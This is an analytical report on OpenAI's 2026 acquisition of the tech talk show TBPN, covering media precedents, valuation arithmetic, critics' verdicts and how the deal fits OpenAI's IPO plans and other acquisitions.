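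The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is probably the best-known advocate of going direct. Its *What is new media in 2026* describes a team that offers "go-direct as a service" to the start-ups the firm invests in. The team films launch videos, edits founders' essays and publishes them through a16z's own channels, including an X account with a million followers and a daily newsletter with 250,000 subscribers.

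According to a16z, founders used to depend on a handful of newspapers and television programmes for respectability and were in serious trouble if they angered one, so they learned to say nothing interesting. A founder with his own channel can publish when he likes, in his own words, to the customers, recruits and investors he most wants to reach. The firm reports that some start-ups won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars after such launches, but it gives no data. It also uses the service to persuade founders to take its money, so the page is partly an advertisement.

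Hostility to the press has also played a part. Defector mentioned Elon Musk's ban on journalists who had covered Twitter, and the lawsuits, secretly funded by the investor Peter Thiel, that destroyed Gawker, a large independent media company. Axios' *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* (2026) added a newer example, the Thiel-backed start-up Objection.AI. Its customers pay to challenge news stories, which human investigators and AI then judge.

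The a16z page also borrows a distinction that suits TBPN well. It defines "insider media" as media that insiders make for other insiders, with the public welcome to listen, and journalism as the work of outsiders for outsiders. This definition of journalism is rather unfair, since plenty of reporters know their industry thoroughly and write for people who work in it. They are outsiders because they don't need the goodwill of the people they cover, and readers pay for that independence. a16z is franker further down the page, where it says that its new media staff mostly do "pretty classic marketing and comms work" with better packaging, and that a story in the right publication can still matter a lot.

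The TBPN deal is an odd case of going direct. When a founder posts a launch video, viewers know who is talking and can discount it accordingly. OpenAI could already address the public this way through its website and Altman's X account. On TBPN, Coogan and Hays do the talking, and OpenAI has promised that they will speak for themselves. OpenAI would be going direct only if it broke that promise, and it would then be speaking under somebody else's name. Lehane seems to have wanted to go direct in the ordinary way as well. He told Gold and Stelter that the hosts' skills would help as OpenAI built "our own franchises and our own channels".

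### Earlier company media

Lehane defended the purchase by pointing out, correctly, that companies have long owned media. But the examples he and others gave differ a good deal, and few of them do much to support his case.

Gold and Stelter compared the purchase to the radio manufacturer RCA's creation of the broadcaster NBC in 1926, which was partly meant to sell radios. But RCA gained whenever people listened to anything, even a comedian making fun of RCA. OpenAI does not sell the devices people watch TBPN on, so it gains mainly if viewers come away thinking better of AI or of OpenAI. That gives it a reason to care about what the hosts say.

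In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Shannon Bond cited *General Electric Theater*, a radio and television show the company sponsored in the 1950s. Ronald Reagan presented it and toured General Electric's factories as its spokesman, much as Coogan and Hays have a second job in marketing. In both cases, likeable presenters represented a large technology company. But Reagan introduced plays with Hollywood actors, and viewers didn't watch them to learn how General Electric's products compared with its competitors'. The show's title also named its sponsor.

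Both Bond and Lehane mentioned MSNBC, the cable news channel that Microsoft and NBC News launched together in 1996. It is the closest match for the conflict of interest, because the channel had to cover Microsoft, including the American government's antitrust case against the company two years later. But its ownership structure is a poor match, because Microsoft shared the channel with a news organisation that had its own reporters, editors and reputation. Microsoft could not have turned MSNBC into a publicity department without a fight with NBC News, while OpenAI has no co-owner at TBPN.

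Lehane's other example was Westinghouse Electric, which bought CBS in 1995. Westinghouse then got rid of most of its industrial businesses to focus on broadcasting and renamed itself CBS.

O'Mara, the historian whom Bond interviewed, grouped TBPN with the media channels that technology companies and investors have launched for themselves, describing them as "vehicles that are advancing the goals of their owners and sponsors". One was *Future*, a website that a16z started in 2021 and soon abandoned. *Future* is the best precedent for TBPN's outlook, since it too was optimistic about technology and came from people who had invested in it. But a16z had to find readers for a new site, whereas TBPN already had a devoted audience when OpenAI bought it. Simo gave the same reason for buying a show instead of creating one, and *Future*'s failure to last suggests she was right.

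To O'Mara, the purchase also looked like a company buying a niche publication "in part because we like it and we can". She thought OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among competitive industry insiders more than among the general public. That view fits the size of TBPN's audience better than The Decoder's theory does.

### The HubSpot comparison

Hunt (2026) offered the most favourable precedent in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*, a commentary for *Fortune*. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, bought the business newsletter *The Hustle* and the podcast *My First Million*, and later the media brands Mindstream and Starter Story. Jonathan Hunt is HubSpot's vice president for media and content, so he is defending the kind of deal that his own department grew out of, but he also knows much more than most of the critics about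 running a company-owned media business.

Hunt recalls that people inside HubSpot first debated how much to control the newsletter they had bought, which he thinks was the wrong debate. Readers subscribed because they trusted the writers or the brand, so a buyer who turned the newsletter into a mouthpiece would destroy the trust it had paid for. HubSpot left its publications editorially independent and made money from them by selling its software to some of their readers. Hunt says the readers' trust carried over to HubSpot. He thinks the audience "doesn't care who signs the checks" as long as the people they like keep producing something worth their time.

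He gives no figures for how many readers stayed, but the account is believable. It may not apply to TBPN, though. A newsletter about starting and running businesses can go weeks without needing to mention HubSpot, so its readers lose little if the writers are soft on their owner. TBPN has reason to discuss OpenAI nearly every day, so its viewers may be wrong not to care who owns it, even if readers of *The Hustle* are right not to.

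Hunt had his own doubts about the business model. TBPN's audience is small, and he thought the usual ways of making money from it, advertising and branded content, would make it hard for a company like OpenAI to sustain editorial independence. HubSpot's alternative, finding customers among the audience, could work for OpenAI's business products, but it would give the hosts another reason to praise them.

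His essay agrees with The Decoder more than he probably intended. He writes that OpenAI is now closer to where people form their opinions, and that winning companies will control how people understand their products and the channels that spread that understanding. The Decoder expected much the same thing and was alarmed by it.

### Imitators

Business Insider predicted that the sale would lead to many TBPN clones. According to the summary in AllMind AI's *Get ready for a wave of TBPN clones*, the publication expected niche live shows in technology, advertising, politics and entertainment, but was unsure whether they could make money for long when viewers already have so much to watch.

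On 20 April a livestream called *Monitoring the Situation*, or MTS, began broadcasting on X around the clock, funded by a16z and individual investors. Axios described it and the TBPN deal as part of the same rush of technology money into news. On MTS, well-known X users react to headlines as they arrive, much like the first hour of TBPN. The a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen presented it as a tool for "sense-making". Axios reported that sceptics saw a well-funded stream of venture capitalists switching tabs between X, Wikipedia and prediction markets (sites for betting on events).

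However, MTS was probably not a response to the sale, because eighteen days is very little time to find investors, hire people and launch a 24-hour channel. The Peak's *Silicon Valley is building its own media ecosystem* described MTS as an outgrowth of the newsletter a16z had started on Substack the year before. The firm may well have learned from TBPN's success on X, but it had been building its own media since at least *Future*. A16z called MTS an "always-on media network" in its interview *Marc Andreessen* (2026), released the day after the launch.

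OpenAI was joining an existing trend when it bought TBPN, though the amount it paid drew wider attention to the trend. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s TBPN talk show deal adds media muscle to encourage AI discourse* noted that the financial technology company Plaid bought the newsletter business This Week in Fintech in late March, and that HubSpot had acquired Starter Story in February.

The deal may have done more to encourage sellers. In April, Mediaite's *One Sheet*, a daily digest of media newsletters, reported on an article by Natalie Jarvey of The Ankler, who had not seen so much podcast dealmaking since the boom that Spotify set off in 2019. "Everyone's for sale right now in the podcast space," one executive told her. Mediaite concluded that the buyers this time were software companies, but the deals it listed offer little support for this. They included an investment led by the Soros family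 in the political network MeidasTouch, and talks about a sale of Vox Media's podcasts. Jarvey expected Hollywood studios and older media companies to be buying too. Of these deals, only the purchase of TBPN gave a company ownership of a daily show that regularly covers it.

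## Whether the purchase was worth its price to OpenAI

Several writers on the business of technology and media thought OpenAI had wasted its money, a criticism that doesn't depend on any ethical objection to the deal. Some of them still admired Coogan and Hays for getting such a high price. Daring Fireball's *Om Malik and Ben Thompson on OpenAI Buying TBPN* (2026) quotes Malik's remark that a confident company "doesn't need to blow $150 million on a YouTube show" to keep its press coverage positive.

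### Paying for praise that had been free

In July, Newcomer told Coogan that he understood why the hosts had sold TBPN but not why OpenAI had bought it. If people already praise you, he asked, "isn't it better that you don't pay them?" Coogan called this objection "the Ben Thompson take".

Ben Thompson, who analyses technology companies for paying subscribers, published an article on the deal in his newsletter, Stratechery (2026), on 6 April. The passages that other writers quoted from it make a wider complaint about OpenAI. Garbage Day's *The Show For Big Tech Sellouts Sold Out To Big Tech*, an issue of Ryan Broderick's newsletter about the internet, quotes Thompson calling the purchase "a deal that makes no sense" and saying it reminded him how many other OpenAI decisions made no sense. In the extract on Daring Fireball, he compared OpenAI to Twitter, which he thinks found a huge market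 by luck and, because of that, never developed a working business. The argument about praise is therefore Newcomer's wording of a view that Coogan attributed to Thompson.

This is a good argument. Praise helps a company because listeners treat it as evidence. If a host with nothing to gain calls Codex the best coding tool, he has presumably tried it and liked it. Once OpenAI pays his salary, that could also explain the compliment, so listeners learn less about Codex from it.

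Coogan gave Newcomer an example of how useful the free praise had been. He recalled that when OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, nobody else supported the idea, but he and Hays were "over the moon" because they love advertising. They asked OpenAI's executives how big the advertising business could get, while other interviewers might have asked why the company was spoiling the product. OpenAI employed neither host at the time. If they defended its next unpopular decision just as sincerely, many viewers would attribute their support to OpenAI's ownership of the show.

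Coogan did not deny the loss of credibility. He told Newcomer that people would always ask whether an opinion came from the hosts' relationship with OpenAI, but that "the value add should outweigh that". This is a reasonable kind of answer, because a company can sensibly give up some credibility for something worth more. But Coogan did not quantify the loss or the benefit, and he is not a neutral judge of whether OpenAI overpaid him.

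Free praise is unreliable. The hosts might have soured on OpenAI, grown tired of broadcasting three hours a day, or sold the show to Google. Owning the show prevents a sale to Google and probably makes the hosts less likely to tire of the work. It doesn't protect OpenAI if they sour on the company, unless OpenAI breaks its promise to let them say what they like.

Abram Brown of The Information saw a different problem in *TBPN's Lovable Underdog Era Ends*. He thought much of the show's appeal came from the hosts' charm, and that this charm had worked especially well while they were outsiders who made traditional media look foolish. He expected it to seem "less endearing" at a corporate giant, at a time when the public was cold towards AI and even colder towards OpenAI. Viewers might therefore enjoy Coogan and Hays less even if they trusted them as much as before.

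Brown wrote that if anyone could teach people to love OpenAI, it was TBPN's two hosts, and he did not predict failure. But he also wrote that he would be sorry to see the show ruined, and he put the odds of OpenAI destroying it at "not, uh, zero".

### The audience and the guests

Garbage Day found that TBPN had fewer than 60,000 followers on YouTube, where its livestreams usually drew between 4,000 and 7,000 views, and around 330,000 on X, where a stream from the week of the sale had about 14,000 views. The show's most popular YouTube video had 370,000 views. The livestream figures add up to about 20,000 views a day, well short of the 70,000 viewers per episode that the *Wall Street Journal* reported across all platforms. Podcast listeners and people who watch later may make up the difference. At an assumed price of $200 million, OpenAI paid about $2,900 for each of the 70,000 viewers the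 *Journal* reported.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Bought a Livestream No One Watches* questioned whether even these viewers were the right ones, since few founders and executives can have time for a three-hour stream every day. That is surely true of the full broadcast, but TBPN also cuts its shows into short clips, which its guests share, and an executive can watch a two-minute clip between meetings. Sponsors evidently thought important people were watching, since they wanted their logos on every clip.

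The hosts had kept the audience small on purpose. Coogan wrote on LinkedIn in March that they were making the show for about 200,000 founders, executives and other people in technology and finance, and that if it ever reached 10 million subscribers, "something has gone very wrong". Lehane told Semafor that OpenAI wanted the audience to grow a great deal. It is hard to see how both the hosts and OpenAI could get what they wanted, since explaining who Satya Nadella is, for example, would help a general audience but bore the people TBPN was made for.

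A small audience can be valuable if it includes the right people. Shira, who has run the media business What's Trending for more than 15 years, described TBPN in *OpenAI bought a media company. Here's what that actually signals* as a place where powerful people speak candidly and insiders question them. TBPN's sponsors included Google and the New York Stock Exchange, neither of which needed it to reach a large audience.

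If the show's value lies in its guests and viewers, though, OpenAI had to avoid driving them away. Semafor thought that turning a hub for the whole technology industry into the "influence arm of one tech giant" would probably put off at least some of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) said that executives at OpenAI's rivals might become harder to book and that the effect on those companies' advertising was unclear, citing Google's sponsorship for Gemini.

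Losing a few rivals would not have emptied the schedule, because TBPN had around a dozen guests a day. But an investor who wants to compare AI companies gets much less from a show on which only one of them appears. OpenAI's own executives would also be speaking to a less useful audience if Google's and Anthropic's customers stopped watching. The purchase could therefore reduce the value of the thing purchased, even if the hosts did everything as well as before. (The later guest list and the return of some advertisers show how far this happened.)

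### Owens's verdict

The media newsletter writer Simon Owens gave the harshest commercial assessment. In *The OpenAI acquisition of TBPN was really dumb*, he rejected every justification he had read for the purchase. He considered Coogan and Hays extremely smart media operators and thought they were right to take the money, because nobody else was likely to offer it.

Owens began with the risk of depending on two people. Most of TBPN's value comes from what its hosts, Coogan and Hays, say on air, so he thought the company would be worthless if they left. Buyers usually deal with this risk by paying part of the price over several years, on condition that the founders stay. That would keep Coogan and Hays at the company but wouldn't ensure that they enjoyed the work, and Owens credits much of the show's success to the obvious fun they have making it.

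Hunt had defended the deal by comparing it to HubSpot's purchases of *The Hustle* and Starter Story. Owens thought HubSpot had bought sensibly, because readers of both run the small and medium-sized businesses that buy its software. But OpenAI needs more than a billion customers to justify its valuation, and a podcast with a regular audience of perhaps 50,000 won't make it noticeably cheaper to find them.

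This argument is convincing for ChatGPT but much less so for the rest of OpenAI's business. The hosts' marketing work is mostly for Codex and business products because, as Coogan told Newcomer, they talk to the heads of large companies "all day long". One such executive can order software for 50,000 employees. For those products, TBPN's audience may suit OpenAI about as well as *The Hustle*'s suits HubSpot.

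Owens called the idea that TBPN could improve AI's reputation perhaps the most delusional argument he had seen. OpenAI had promised not to interfere with the show, so he did not see how the company could use it to spread its messages. He also said the viewers were technology founders who had already embraced AI, so OpenAI would be "preaching to the choir".

The second point is true of AI in general, but those founders have not all embraced OpenAI. They choose between its models and those of Anthropic and Google, and some spend a great deal on them, so persuading even a few to switch could be worth a lot. But owning the show hurts OpenAI most with these founders, the viewers it has most reason to want, and this is where Newcomer's objection is strongest. They may not care who pays Coogan when he says that AI will help doctors, but they will care very much when he says that Codex is better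 than Anthropic's coding tool.

The remaining possible justification for the price is the hosts' marketing work, which does not depend on anyone trusting the show. Owens accepted that this was an argument, but thought $200 million was "a dumb amount to pay for some part-time consultants" who had never marketed a company of OpenAI's size and had a daily show to make. He concluded that Altman had seen a "shiny new plaything" and bought it because he could. Garbage Day's first explanation was, similarly, that rich people like buying things that other rich people like.

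The price looks absurd for two marketers, though prices for talent in the AI industry were already strange. SiliconANGLE pointed out that OpenAI has a record of paying heavily for people it wants. Paying $200 million for two hosts and their staff is not unusual compared with the $100 million offers to researchers in 2025. But a good researcher may improve a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and it is harder to believe that advice on podcasts and launch videos could earn as much.

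### The case for the deal

SiliconANGLE suggested that OpenAI might well have bought TBPN mainly for its hosts' marketing knowledge, since the show brought in so little revenue. Hays had earlier founded a network that matched brands with YouTube creators. SiliconANGLE also noted that OpenAI was reportedly planning a smart speaker for as early as February 2027 and smart glasses for the following year, and would need much more marketing to sell them to the public. Even Owens praised the hosts' marketing record. They had gotten popular accounts to repost their clips, and had bought a Super Bowl commercial and billboards largely to get press coverage.

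Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, offered three reasons why the purchase "isn't totally crazy". The first was that OpenAI would gain a way to distribute its own marketing and communications, and perhaps people to fill the gap in its communications staff. The second was that Americans are considerably less optimistic about AI than people in China, and a programme favourable to AI could help change this. The third was that live video is one of the more trustworthy kinds of media when AI can fake so much else.

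The staffing part of the first reason is the strongest, because OpenAI lacked a communications chief and the hosts are good at publicity. The distribution part is more doubtful. OpenAI can advertise on the show, and Coogan says it does so for Codex, but it could have done that as a sponsor. Owens's objection that the show reaches people who are already persuaded applies to the second reason, though the hosts' advice might still improve what OpenAI says elsewhere.

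Garbage Day, which despises the show, lends support to Shontell's third reason. It noted that OpenAI had closed its video app Sora and then bought a livestream made by people, which OpenAI's software cannot replace. Broderick concluded that OpenAI was buying "trust" or "authenticity", and he thinks AI companies have destroyed a good deal of it. Pixel Envy found this theory reasonable. Jim Louderback, whom Owens quotes, thought the hosts had built a real defence against AI by putting their personalities first, and predicted that within two years AI would take over the audience of anyone who mainly delivers information.

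All this is a good reason to start or invest in a live show with likeable hosts, but a weaker reason for an AI company to own one. A live broadcast can assure viewers that a real person is talking, but they also want to know whether he means what he says, and that depends partly on who employs him. Broderick expected OpenAI to destroy the trust it had bought. He also recalled that Simo, while at Facebook, had been behind its push into Facebook Watch, for which the company commissioned many shows that "no one watched". Unlike those shows, TBPN already had viewers when OpenAI bought it.

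TheWrap concluded that OpenAI was "essentially buying TBPN for the vibes", citing the hosts' enthusiasm for technology and their close connection with viewers. It ruled out journalism as a motive because the hosts do not report, political influence because they avoid politics, and advertising income because OpenAI was closing that business. Altman gave Axios a similar explanation, saying the hosts were fun, avoided sensationalism and went into real technical depth.

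Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group said OpenAI was "chasing vibes", which apparently gave CNBC's *'Chasing vibes'* its title. But he also called the deal a "fairly small bet for a lot of attention", according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Acquires TBPN, a Tech Talk Show, Amidst Narrative Shift Efforts*. He was comparing it with the $122 billion OpenAI had just raised.

The purchase did get OpenAI attention. Coogan remembers the news taking over his X feed for days, and the reaction being somewhat negative. But OpenAI already had plenty of attention in April 2026, and a burst of jokes about a podcast is not obviously worth paying for. Newman's point about size is more interesting, and can be checked with some arithmetic.

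### What the price implies

The *Financial Times* reported a price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, a wide range, so the table below uses three assumed prices. It compares each with TBPN's 2025 revenue of $5 million, the roughly $30 million TBPN expected for 2026, and OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

| Assumed price | Multiple of expected 2026 revenue | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Share of OpenAI's valuation |
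|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.3 | 20 | 0.012% |
| $200 million | 6.7 | 40 | 0.023% |
| $300 million | 10 | 60 | 0.035% |

The price looks very different in the two revenue columns because TBPN expected its revenue to grow sixfold in a year. A buyer who believed the forecast could call $200 million fairly reasonable, but one who trusted only completed years would find it extravagant. The price is 13.3 times the earlier 2026 revenue goal of $15 million that Axios reported.

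Buyers look at revenue multiples because revenue usually leads to profit. If TBPN kept half of its expected $30 million in revenue as profit, which is possible with a staff of 11, a buyer who paid $200 million would recover the money in a little over 13 years, or sooner if the show kept growing. Coogan made a similar argument to Newcomer, saying that the show was still profitable and that even a high price would pay back over some number of years. He also said that OpenAI had not bought TBPN specifically for its revenue or profit. On the day of the sale, the show's own account joked about improving its profit margins, as if a private equity firm had bought it.

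But in April OpenAI was planning to end the advertising, TBPN's only large source of income. It would then not collect the revenue in the table, and would also have to pay for the staff and studio. The multiple is therefore some guide to the compensation the sellers would want for giving up a growing business, but almost no guide to what OpenAI would get. The later return of about ten advertisers improves the finances, but OpenAI agreed to the price before that happened.

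OpenAI could have sponsored the show instead of buying it. If all the sponsors together were going to pay $30 million in 2026, $200 million would have bought every sponsorship for more than six years at that rate. Sponsors also got the hosts' marketing advice off air, so OpenAI could have bought one sponsorship for a small fraction of the price and received advertisements and advice without affecting the hosts' independence. By buying the company, it gained more of the hosts' time, since they now have fewer sponsors to advise, and some assurance that they would not go to work for a competitor. Those are real advantages, but they have to justify nearly all of the difference in price between a sponsorship and the whole company.

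The last column shows that OpenAI could afford the deal, as Newman said, but not that the deal was good. The company could make thousands of foolish purchases of this size and describe each one as a rounding error. A valuation is also an estimate of what all the company's shares are worth, based on what investors paid for some of them, not cash it can spend. Compared with the $122 billion funding round, $200 million is still only about 0.16%, but that percentage doesn't measure what OpenAI received in return.

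The small percentage does help Newman's case in another way, because the purchase could be likely to fail and still be worth trying. The analyst Neil Cybart, in Above Avalon's *Acquiring TBPN Is an OpenAI Hail Mary Pass*, compared the deal to the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game and gave it low odds of success. Even at odds of 1 in 100, a $200 million purchase would break even on average if success raised OpenAI's value by 2.3%, or about $20 billion. Better public feeling about AI could conceivably raise it that much. But we can only guess whether a talk show for 70,000 technology enthusiasts has even a 1% chance of bringing that about, and OpenAI's valuation moves so much for other reasons that nobody could detect the effect afterwards.

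Sales to businesses would be easier to check. If OpenAI wanted a 10% annual return on $200 million, it would need $20 million a year in extra profit from the show and the hosts' advice, after paying for both. Twenty large customers, each bringing in $1 million of profit a year, would be enough if they would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

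## How the deal was read alongside OpenAI's expected IPO and other acquisitions

OpenAI bought TBPN just after closing a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion, when many people expected it to go public before the end of 2026. Some commentators inferred that OpenAI wanted the show to help it sell shares. Others pointed out that OpenAI had recently told its staff to concentrate on its main products, or that TBPN looked nothing like the companies OpenAI had bought before.

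### The IPO reading

In his *Fortune* newsletter of 3 April, Oreskovic found it odd that a company which had just warned staff against "side quests" was buying a talk show. But he suggested that TBPN might be closer to OpenAI's main business than it looked, because the company had an image problem. Google and Anthropic were taking some of its market share, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had made OpenAI look like the villain. Bloomberg had also reported that week that demand for OpenAI's shares was weakening on the secondary market, where shareholders sell stakes in private companies. Oreskovic wrote that OpenAI needed "a narrative reset, asap" if it wanted to go public in 2026.

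The weak demand for OpenAI's shares is Oreskovic's best evidence. Transformer reported the same day that hedge funds and venture capital firms were struggling to sell OpenAI shares on one marketplace, where buyers seemed more interested in Anthropic. This is consistent with OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, because a company can fill a private round with a limited number of large investors, some of whom may also do business with it. An IPO has to attract many investors who could easily buy something else, and buyers on the secondary market are probably a better guide to their views. So Oreskovic had good reason to believe that OpenAI still had to persuade investors.

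It is less clear that TBPN could do it. The show's audience suits the purpose better than most because Coogan and Hays make the show partly for people in finance, and even a few hundred fund managers can control a great deal of money. But a fund manager deciding whether to put $500 million into OpenAI will study the accounts and talk to analysts, and will know that OpenAI owns the show.

Oreskovic qualified his argument. He wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew what it really planned to do with the show, and he treated the 2026 IPO as speculation. He first suggested that TBPN might be a main quest but ended by calling it a side quest.

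A newsletter called Memorandum was more certain. Memorandum's *OpenAI's Media Grab & The Illusion Of Independence* rejected the idea that the purchase was a vanity project or a rounding error. It stressed the dates: OpenAI announced the deal on the day it closed the funding round, weeks before a fraud trial and months before a planned IPO at $1 trillion. (Other accounts have the round closing slightly earlier.)

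The timing of the announcement is weak evidence of a motive. OpenAI first approached TBPN earlier in the year, so the date depended partly on how long the two sides took to agree. OpenAI also raises money, fights lawsuits and releases products so often that almost any date would have been close to some important event.

### What is known about the motive

OpenAI's executives explained the purchase several times in April as a matter of communications. In a memo that OpenAI published, Simo wrote that she had been thinking about "the future of how we communicate". Altman talked about AI's need for better marketing, and Lehane about building the company's own channels. None of them mentioned the IPO in these statements. They may still have had it in mind, but the link comes from commentators.

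The Information's *Why OpenAI's Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* reports that Simo acted after a series of public relations stumbles. That fits her memo well, because OpenAI would have had less reason to reject the standard playbook if it thought its communications were working.

Some of the stumbles may be on Oreskovic's list. Another may be an episode reported in Transformer's 3 April briefing, in which some child safety groups left a coalition called Parents & Kids Safe AI after realising that OpenAI was funding it. There is no evidence that Simo had this episode in mind when she bought TBPN, but it shows how badly people can react when they learn late that OpenAI is supporting a friendly organisation. OpenAI at least announced its ownership of TBPN on the first day.

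Axios stayed close to OpenAI's own account, describing the deal as part of an effort to shape the public conversation about AI as well as release tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) gave a similar purpose, and neither explanation depends on OpenAI going public.

The two motives are compatible. Any company about to sell shares would like better publicity, and an executive repairing OpenAI's reputation in the spring of 2026 would almost certainly have had a possible IPO in mind. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have bought TBPN without an IPO in prospect, but it probably would have, because it had an image problem, a vacancy at the top of its communications staff and a chief executive who loved the show. Some of Oreskovic's evidence also comes too late to explain the decision. OpenAI approached TBPN well before Bloomberg reported weak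 demand on the secondary market, though its executives may have known about that demand earlier.

OpenAI's expected IPO is a reasonable guess at why the deal seemed urgent or worth a high price. The communications motive is much better documented, in OpenAI's own statements and in reporting about the person who made the decision.

### The order to drop side quests

The charge of inconsistency is simpler because it concerns OpenAI's actions rather than its thinking. University of Washington's *Why OpenAI bought the tech talk show TBPN* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, says the order to cut back on side quests was meant to focus on AI products for businesses. Besides closing Sora, OpenAI paused plans for an erotic chatbot.

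The Information's headline placed the purchase in the middle of Simo's "crusade" against side quests. Simo was behind both the cuts and the purchase, so critics could not blame poor coordination between departments. Daring Fireball made its criticism in a headline, describing OpenAI as "supposedly" tightening its focus on its core products.

Whether TBPN was a side quest depends on what OpenAI's focus was supposed to be. Oreskovic described the core mission as improving the GPT models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A talk show is a distraction by that standard, but so is most of what any large company does, such as accounting. NPR described the priority as selling AI to businesses, which TBPN fits better because the hosts' marketing work is mostly for AI products for businesses.

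Lehane offered a third standard when he told CNN that the focus concerned computing power. It works quite well for the comparison with Sora, because generating video takes a lot of the chips that OpenAI also needs for ChatGPT and for training new models, while Coogan and Hays need a studio and some cameras. TBPN also came with its own staff, so OpenAI did not have to take engineers off other work to run it.

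But a company can run short of executives' time as well as computing power. Buying even a small company takes up that time, and Simo was already running both applications and communications. If Lehane's standard were the whole policy, staff could have pursued any number of side quests as long as they didn't use computing power, which is presumably not what Simo meant.

The criticism is also about fairness to the staff. OpenAI had just dropped projects that some employees had worked hard on, and then its leaders bought a show that Altman called his favourite. A good explanation may not have helped much with employees who had lost a project they cared about. Some employees took the announcement for a late April Fools' joke, which suggests that the cuts had led them to expect something else.

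The purchase was less inconsistent than the headlines suggested, mostly because it used up little of what the order was meant to save. It was still an odd purchase for Simo, who was running the campaign, and Bloomberg reported that she acknowledged it was unusual.

### OpenAI's other purchases

By April 2026 OpenAI had been buying companies for almost three years. A list of its acquisitions by the start-up news site TechRound begins in 2023 with Global Illumination, a New York company that used AI to build creative tools. In 2024 came Multi, which made software for programmers to share their screens, and most of its team joined OpenAI almost at once. The purchases since then have been larger and more varied:

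| Company | Date of purchase | What it made | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| io | May 2025 | AI hardware, with the former Apple designer Jony Ive | Moved into making devices |
| Statsig | September 2025 | Tools for testing changes to a product | Kept serving its customers and gave its founder a senior job |
| Roi | October 2025 | A personal finance app | Shut the app and deleted customers' data |
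| Neptune | December 2025 | Software for monitoring the training of AI models | Took over a tool it already used heavily |
| TBPN | April 2026 | A daily talk show | Kept it on air and gave its staff marketing work |
| Hiro | Spring 2026 | An AI personal finance product | Began shutting the product down |
| NextSlide | August 2026 | Software that turns notes into presentations | Moved the team to ChatGPT |

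TBPN was a small purchase compared with io and Statsig. OpenAI paid $6.5 billion for io and $1.1 billion for Statsig, according to *OpenAI buys NextSlide as it builds an office suite inside ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026). If TBPN cost $200 million, io cost more than 32 times as much.

The purposes differ more than the prices do. Stan found a consistent pattern in OpenAI's shopping: it buys a small team with a working product, and the team ends up inside ChatGPT while the brand disappears. NextSlide is a very pure example. It was about a year old when OpenAI bought it, and its website now carries nothing but a note from the founder, Ahmed Beshry, saying that the team is helping to build ChatGPT. Documents and file handling were already there, so presentations brought OpenAI closer to a full set of office software. (This puts it in competition with PowerPoint, which belongs to Microsoft, its largest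 investor.)

The most important difference between TBPN and the other acquisitions is that OpenAI promised to keep the TBPN brand alive. If Coogan and Hays had closed the show and joined ChatGPT's marketing department, there probably wouldn't have been a week of discussion about editorial independence.

OpenAI's purchase of TBPN resembled its purchase of Neptune in that its own people already liked and used both. OpenAI was one of Neptune's biggest customers and depended on it as a supplier. Simo told staff that many of them already watched TBPN and relied on it to follow the industry.

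OpenAI's researchers would get as much from Neptune, a tool for tracking training runs, if no other company had access to it, and they might even prefer that. TBPN is a talk show and would be nearly worthless to OpenAI if only the company's staff watched it, because its value depends on outside viewers, who can stop watching.

Statsig is closer to TBPN in this respect. OpenAI let Statsig keep serving its existing customers, who had some reason to worry about a supplier owned by an AI company. Its founder, Vijaye Raji, became OpenAI's chief technology officer of applications. Statsig's customers, though, could judge whether the testing tools still worked after the sale more easily than TBPN's viewers can judge whether the hosts are still being frank.

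The device company io is the best candidate for a stranger OpenAI purchase than TBPN. OpenAI had never made hardware, and it spent 32 times as much on io as it is assumed to have spent on the show. If a side quest is anything outside the core products, io was a far bigger one. But OpenAI hopes to sell the devices, so io could eventually become a core product, which is hard to imagine for a talk show.

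Some of the smaller deals don't fit the new focus very well either. Hiro made a personal finance product, and OpenAI bought it the same spring its executives were telling staff to concentrate on business customers. NextSlide does fit, since businesses make a lot of presentations. TBPN drew more of the criticism for inconsistency, probably because journalists find a talk show more interesting than a budgeting app.

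Anthropic also made an acquisition that week, reportedly paying around $400 million for Coefficient Bio, which develops AI tools for discovering drugs. That is about twice the price assumed for TBPN, and drug development is also quite different from making chatbots. But Anthropic could hope to sell such tools to pharmaceutical companies, and the deal didn't raise the question of whether Coefficient Bio would stay independent.

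### Hiro, TBPN and the term "acqui-hire"

TechCrunch's podcast *Equity* discussed the Hiro and TBPN deals together. In *OpenAI's existential questions*, TechCrunch's article about the episode, presenter Sean O'Kane suggests that the deals address "two big existential problems" for OpenAI. Hiro's team might help OpenAI make a product that gives customers more reason to stay than a chatbot does, and that they would pay more for. TBPN might help OpenAI improve its public image.

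There is some truth in calling public image "existential", even if the word sounds exaggerated, because AI companies need permission to build data centres and the politics were getting worse for them. Transformer's briefing that week was mostly about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres nationally until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe and spread its economic gains. Transformer gave the bill practically no chance of becoming law, but mentioned several new polls that showed growing concern about AI. A company that needs ever more computing power could be in serious trouble if such a bill passed.

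TBPN is a strange remedy for that problem, since its viewers were never likely to support the ban.

O'Kane may also separate the purposes of the two deals too neatly. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that OpenAI now makes most of its money from sales to businesses. The finance start-up's product is for consumers, whereas Coogan and Hays spend some of their afternoons on products for large companies. The talk show might therefore do more than the finance start-up to help OpenAI find something people will pay more for. However, good marketing advice can't replace a good product, and there are no sales figures to test whether the show would help more.

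TechCrunch said both purchases appeared to be classic acqui-hires, in which OpenAI bought the companies mainly to employ their staff. Shontell raised the same possibility for TBPN in Fortune (2026). The evidence for this is good in Hiro's case, because its product is shutting down, according to a summary of the episode on AI Directory, and there is little left to buy except the people.

The same test gives a different result for TBPN, because the show is still running. If OpenAI had wanted only the hosts' skills, it would have made sense to cancel the programme and have them work on marketing full-time. Instead, OpenAI kept them in the studio for most of the working day, so it must have thought the show itself had value.

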